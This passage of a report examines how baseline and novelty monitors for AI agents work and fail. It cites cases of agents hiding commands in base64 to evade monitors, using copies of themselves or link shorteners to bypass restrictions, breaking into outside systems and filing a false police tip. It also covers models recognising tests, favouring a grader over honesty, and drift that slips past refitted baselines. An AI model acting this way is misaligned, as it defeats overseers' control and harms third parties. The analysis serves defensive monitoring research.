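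The service also covers only agents built with a recent version of Google's Python toolkit and set up to record their prompts and responses. Other agents do not appear in the monitoring list, so a company that relied on the list could overlook them.

### Security teams on what is normal

A statistical layer needs some description of normal sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports on a survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software and so has an interest in the subject. Nearly half the respondents said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective.

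Few respondents were in the middle, which may mean that their agents differ a great deal. An agent that compiles the same report every night is much easier to describe than a general assistant. But the survey recorded opinions rather than detection rates, and some answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people. Yet 76% had baselines for people's sign-ins, while only about half had them for AI agents and about half for other software accounts.

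The article's explanations are more convincing than its percentages. An agent may open systems that the person it works for never uses, and choose steps that nobody specified. To judge whether this is normal, a security team has to know the task, whose permissions the agent used and how each step served the task.

One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. An agent that runs so briefly has no history for a baseline, so the team would have to compare it with other agents and would again face the problem of a population baseline.

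### A monitor that reads for meaning

OpenAI instead uses a language model to monitor its internal coding agents. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes how the model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews an agent's sessions after the fact. It reads everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and written reasoning, and checks for conflicts with what the agent's instructions asked for or allowed.

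This monitor evaluates what an agent's actions mean rather than how far they depart from a baseline. If most coding agents skipped a test that their instructions required, the skipping would become part of the baseline, but a monitor given the instructions could still flag every case. It could also pass a session unlike any before it if the agent did what it was supposed to do.

OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic came mainly from custom or local setups, so it is not a random sample, and agents in these unusual setups may be more likely than most to behave unusually.

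The monitor found several kinds of misbehaviour:

- Agents disguised commands in base64, an encoding that turns data into plain characters, to get around monitors.
- They called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions.
- They tried to upload files to the public internet.
- They tried to slip instructions of their own to users.

OpenAI had not found any real cases of sabotage, scheming towards a hidden goal, or deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI, the agents worked around obstacles because they were too eager to finish the task.

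Monitoring agents can involve a lot of interpretation. In one case, an agent received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times and eventually began replying with instructions for the user, including a command to delete the folder that holds login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. That may well be right, but the agent could also have been trying to make the questions stop. A language model can recognise that the command is dangerous even if it can't establish why the agent wrote it.

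The evidence on recall is encouraging but limited. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others that they had not. However, employees mostly report what they notice, so these cases are probably easier to detect than average. A better test would be to plant subtle misbehaviour in real sessions and measure how much of it the monitor flags. OpenAI's researchers have said that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks is a high priority. They also run several monitors on each session, including older models, which should help if the newest model shares the agent's blind spots.

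### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models provides an example of base rates at the scale of an AI company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

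Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and the fourth case was in that set. Anthropic found the omission only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

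The design resembles Google's, except that the first stage looked for a specific sign instead of anything unusual. Incidents occurred about once per 120 million transcripts, so both stages had to discard harmless cases very reliably. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. Recovering the four known incidents is a useful test of the search, but four cases are too few to estimate its recall precisely, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

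A search like this finds incidents months later, but Anthropic now also has a monitor that acts immediately on one kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Every false alarm therefore ends a legitimate task, which is easier to accept for a narrow and dangerous kind of behaviour than for all unusual behaviour.

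### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that a website restricted to people with an access token or paid access. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

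In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is also the pattern OpenAI described in March. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The sensitive form was a police tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it on July 18, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable".

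OpenAI's 30 minutes and Anthropic's 72 days are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure covers only serious cases that the monitor has flagged, and it measures how soon they go to a person for review. A case that the monitor misses could stay hidden for as long as the false tip did, or longer.

The tip also shows a difficulty for monitors that compare behaviour with instructions. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, type in personal details, or send anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. A monitor using these instructions would have had to decide whether a false statement to the police counts as "destructive". Most people would probably say it does, but a literal reader might not.

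None of this shows whether a novelty score would have done better. To find out, someone would have to fit a baseline to ordinary runs of the same task and score the run that produced the tip.

### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders have had few chances to check how well these internal monitors work. METR staff assessed part of Anthropic's case for the safety of its models in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour.

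Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

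Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

Their reasoning still points to a problem for Anthropic. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and the company will have to rely more on monitoring that its reviewers already considered weaker than it looked.

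## When the monitored system adapts

Unlike a heart or an engine, an AI agent can behave differently because someone is monitoring it. Its developers may retrain it using the monitor's results, and some models can detect when people are testing them. An agent's behavior can also change for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as new users and new tools.

These changes can make a baseline misleading in four ways. The baseline can become outdated when the system changes for good reasons. If the operator keeps refitting it, a slow change for the worse can become part of the baseline. It can be unsound from the start if the operator fitted it to behaviour that was already bad. The system can also respond to the score, and a low score may then stop being evidence of normal behaviour.

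### Stale baselines

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists ordinary reasons why a deployed model's behaviour shifts: its users and the documents it searches change, and its provider updates it. The model's answers also influence what users ask next, so successive sessions are not independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Even a modest shift in normal scores can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian and the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. If an update raises the average score by half a standard deviation, 13% of healthy runs will trigger false alarms, and a full standard deviation raises that to 26%. An update that lowers the average by a standard deviation cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but the monitor will also miss faults that it would have caught before.

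Xie suggests several responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review and switching off the affected feature. The order matters because an operator who recalibrates before finding out why the alarm sounded may include the behavior that triggered it in the new baseline.

### Refitting can absorb harm

Many monitors refit their baselines on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. Suppose an operator moves the baseline 10% of the way towards the agent's latest behaviour every week. Meanwhile, the agent skips slightly more of its safety checks each week, which raises its average score by 0.04 standard deviations. The gap between the agent and the baseline grows until each week's refit cancels that week's drift:

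gap = weekly drift / share corrected = 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4

After a year the agent has moved about 2.1 standard deviations from where it started, but the gap never exceeds 0.4. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would accumulate only noise. This can happen without the agent hiding anything, although an impostor can corrupt a typing profile in the same way.

If the operator moved the baseline by only 1% a week, the gap could eventually reach 4 standard deviations. But a harmless update could then cause months of false alarms, as with the slow-moving spacecraft threshold.

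### A baseline that was never sound

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes a failure that began before any monitor could have learned what was normal. Three language models each held 30 conversations of 100 turns. Each turn changed a record, such as a budget or stock list, and then asked a question about it. A program calculated the correct answer.

The models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns, 25% to 31% in the next fifteen, and about 10% after that. The same drop occurred in conversations where the questions never got harder. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14%, compared with 82% to 86% when the models received a correct summary of the record instead of the whole conversation.

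Şenol also tracked measures that need no correct answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Lack of contradiction between steps of reasoning | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of repeated reasoning | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The model's reasoning became more uniform as its answers became worse. Şenol suggests that a model with the wrong balance in its ledger can reason consistently from it, turn after turn. This is plausible, but the experiment did not separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer conversation.

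The monitors in the study averaged each measure over 20 turns, but most of the accuracy was lost by turn 20. Şenol set the monitors' thresholds on conversations of constant difficulty, which were meant to represent normal operation but contained the same loss of accuracy. In most configurations, even a monitor given the correct answers could not keep its false-alarm rate to 5%. Monitors using the other measures detected at most 11% of planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

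None of these measures is a prediction error, and the three models are well behind the current best. Even the hardest questions were too easy for the study when given to Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model. Better models may therefore avoid this particular collapse. But any monitor that learns from a session's opening turns will have the same weakness if the session goes wrong early.

### Models that recognise a test

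An operator could avoid an unsound baseline by collecting normal runs in a carefully supervised test. This works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use.

Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were tests. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three families of closed models. The study did not measure whether the models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

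The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress statements that it was being tested. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering internal signals of test recognition also changed how models responded to harmful requests.

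Other experiments found much smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing open-weight models' written remarks about being tested changed their answers only slightly, if at all. A 2025 study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found only five whose rates of complying with requests differed by more than 1% between the two settings.

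These results may be compatible, because the experiments changed different things. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so deleting a written remark may leave the recognition intact. Altering activations changes the model's internal processing more directly, but it may also affect something besides test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that considered the problem serious enough to decline to issue an assessment of a leading model, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

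These experiments did not fit a novelty monitor, so the consequences for one are an inference. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, a baseline from tests would make its real misbehaviour look unusual, as the operator wants. But every harmless difference between tests and real work would look unusual too, and the operator could miss the real alarms among the false ones. A baseline from real use avoids those false alarms but may include the misbehaviour.

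### Gaming a published rule

A different problem arises when the monitored system responds to the score. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in people for years. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their homes. That number is a good predictor of success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

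Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people. "Contestant" knows the rule and can change from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worth 2, and Contestant will pay any cost below that. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original x.

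Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04 on the same scale. If the school sets its threshold at 100, every family that owns more than 50 books will buy enough to qualify. If it sets the threshold at 150, only families that already own more than 100 will find it worthwhile to qualify. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but many of their families have to buy up to 50 useless books.

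A monitor's designer could likewise lower the alarm threshold to allow for agents that adjust their behaviour to look normal. Healthy agents with unusual tasks would then have to work in a more ordinary way or raise alarms. The designer would also need to know how difficult each adjustment is for an agent. Hardt and colleagues prove that for some measures of this difficulty, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption.

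Their test on spam from a Brazilian social network suggests measuring features that a spammer can't change without defeating the message's purpose, such as a link to malicious software. Other features are easy to change. Their method did better than a standard classifier even when gaming was limited and their estimates of how much each change would hamper the spammer were inaccurate. But its accuracy still declines as gaming increases, according to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026).

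A monitor for an AI agent should preferably score actions that a harmful plan would need, such as sending data outside the company, rather than incidental features such as message length. An agent's anomaly score can also fall because the agent has improved rather than gamed the monitor, as when it stops calling a broken tool.

### Predictions that change behaviour

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and others introduced a broader framework called performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that this framework makes assumptions about how smoothly behaviour responds to a prediction, whereas strategic classification starts from what the people involved want. Performative prediction could therefore apply to an agent that has no goal concerning its monitor.

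Suppose a monitor's baseline is m tool calls per session. Without a monitor, the developers would let the agent make 20 calls. To limit alarms, they adjust it each month so that it averages halfway between 20 and the current baseline, and the monitor then refits:

new baseline = 10 + 0.5 · m

If the baseline starts at 8, successive refits move it to 14, 17 and 18.5, approaching 20. At 20, the baseline correctly predicts the behaviour it helps to produce, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. They worked out when repeated retraining converges to such a point. It does here because the agent moves only half as far as the baseline. If the agent moved further than the baseline each time, each refit would change the baseline by more than the last.

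The stable baseline would have an average error of zero even if 12 of the 20 calls were useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves much more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them, though the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The theorem is about society, so extending it to agent monitors is an inference, but it suggests that a refitted baseline's small errors are poor evidence that the agent is behaving well.

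### A model that learned to please its grader

Reinforcement learning puts stronger pressure on a model than a published rule does on parents. It repeatedly adjusts the model toward outputs that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

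Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another was taught the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

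They ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement-learning run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

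To check whether the later version had just learned the documents better, Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions from the same run on harmless conflicts over coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other authorities. Better learning from documents in general should have affected both kinds of conflict.

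Two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. The shift in one coding habit, averaged over the grader's conflicts with the other three authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

The trend over training comes from a single run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks, so it does not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. It also depends on the invented documents changing only the intended beliefs, which the researchers could not fully verify.

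Højmark and colleagues count a deployed monitor as a kind of grader, but the grader in their experiments scored code, and they did not train a model on a novelty score. If developers rewarded low novelty scores, training would probably favour actions that are likely under the baseline, whether or not those actions are harmless. A model that already seeks a grader's approval might also treat the monitor as another grader. Both are reasonable inferences from the experiments, but the researchers did not measure either effect.

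### How long a small change can last

However a change comes about, mathematics limits how quickly a monitor can detect it. For a lasting change, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the average number of actions between false alarms and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new behaviour differs from normal. Each new action supplies D units of evidence on average, and the monitor needs about ln(γ) units before it can raise an alarm without too many false ones. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) traces this result to the statistician Gary Lorden, who showed in 1971 that CUSUM achieves the limit as false alarms become very rare.

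Suppose an agent normally takes some rare action, such as changing a file's permissions, in 2% of its steps. If the rate rises to a new value q, then

D = q · ln(q / 0.02) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / 0.98)

With one false alarm per 10,000 actions, ln(γ) is 9.2. For a rise to 3%, D is 0.0022, so the formula gives a delay of about 4,200 actions. For a rise to 10%, D is 0.084 and the delay is about 110 actions.

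The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it overstates the delay for small changes like these. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) derives a more accurate version for behaviour close to normal. It gives delays of about 1,000 actions for the rise to 3% and about 60 for the rise to 10%. With these shorter delays, the smaller change still produces more extra rare actions before the alarm, about ten compared with about five.

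Real monitors are slower, partly because these calculations assume advance information about which action will become more common and by how much. A novelty monitor has neither piece of information. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared the theoretical minimum delay with the delays of detectors that look for the point where a language model starts to make things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the change, but they caught it in less than a third of cases. Their delay was 56 to 66 tokens when missed cases were included. Those detectors had been trained on labelled examples, which a novelty monitor usually lacks.

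### Frozen baselines and separate scores

An operator can guard against slow absorption by keeping a frozen copy of the original baseline. In the example of the agent that skipped more safety checks, a CUSUM against the frozen copy would start rising in about the 13th week, when the drift passes the allowance of 0.5. The frozen copy will become outdated, so it makes sense to run it alongside the moving baseline and have its alarms trigger a review instead of an automatic shutdown. If the review finds that the change was harmless, the operator can freeze a new copy.

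Freezing the baseline doesn't help if it was bad from the start. Şenol recommends first checking that the reference period is free of the problem the monitor is meant to detect. This requires other evidence about whether the early runs went well.

Developers can also keep the novelty score out of training. This removes the direct pressure to produce low scores, but some indirect pressure may remain. If a company tries ten versions of an agent and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms, it is still selecting for low scores. Keeping the detection rule secret doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions.

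If developers keep the anomaly score out of training, they lose an easy way to train away odd behaviour. This still seems worthwhile for at least one monitor, because a low score is much weaker evidence about an agent once a company has trained the agent to score low.

### Checking outcomes

The most direct response to an unsound baseline is to check results independently. Someone can recalculate an answer, inspect a changed file or ask a customer whether the refund arrived. Dubey's checks of totals and required calls worked this way, though few tasks have such clear answers.

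Some of the checked runs should be chosen at random rather than for their high scores. If 3% of runs are bad, checking 100 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one, however normal the bad runs look. Measuring a decline in accuracy takes more checks. Şenol calculates that if accuracy is normally 80%, a test on 20 answers with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 24 percentage points. Pooling 120 answers from six conversations reduces the detectable drop to 10 points, and pooling 360 answers from 18 conversations reduces it to 5.

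Like a novelty score, an outcome check can lose its value if developers reward the model for passing it. The two open models in Højmark and colleagues' study had learned to pass tests without doing the tasks properly. The company therefore needs to keep some outcome checks out of training as well.

### Having to look normal

One argument for novelty monitoring is that the need to look normal restricts a system even if it knows how the monitor works. The limit on detection delay supports this argument because it does not depend on secrecy. A well-designed monitor will soon catch an agent that suddenly starts taking a rare action in 10% of its steps. Ramtin and colleagues show that a change close enough to normal can go undetected for about as long as the average wait for a false alarm, but under their assumptions the total damage it causes grows more slowly than that wait.

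Prediction-error monitoring is useful against a plan that needs hundreds of unusual actions, such as copying a large database one record at a time, if the monitor counts those actions. It is much less useful if a single command can delete the only backup, because an alarm would come too late. It also gives little protection when an agent can do harm through an action it takes every day, for example by paying the wrong supplier.

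A broad baseline, such as a general assistant's, also restricts an agent less than a narrow one does.
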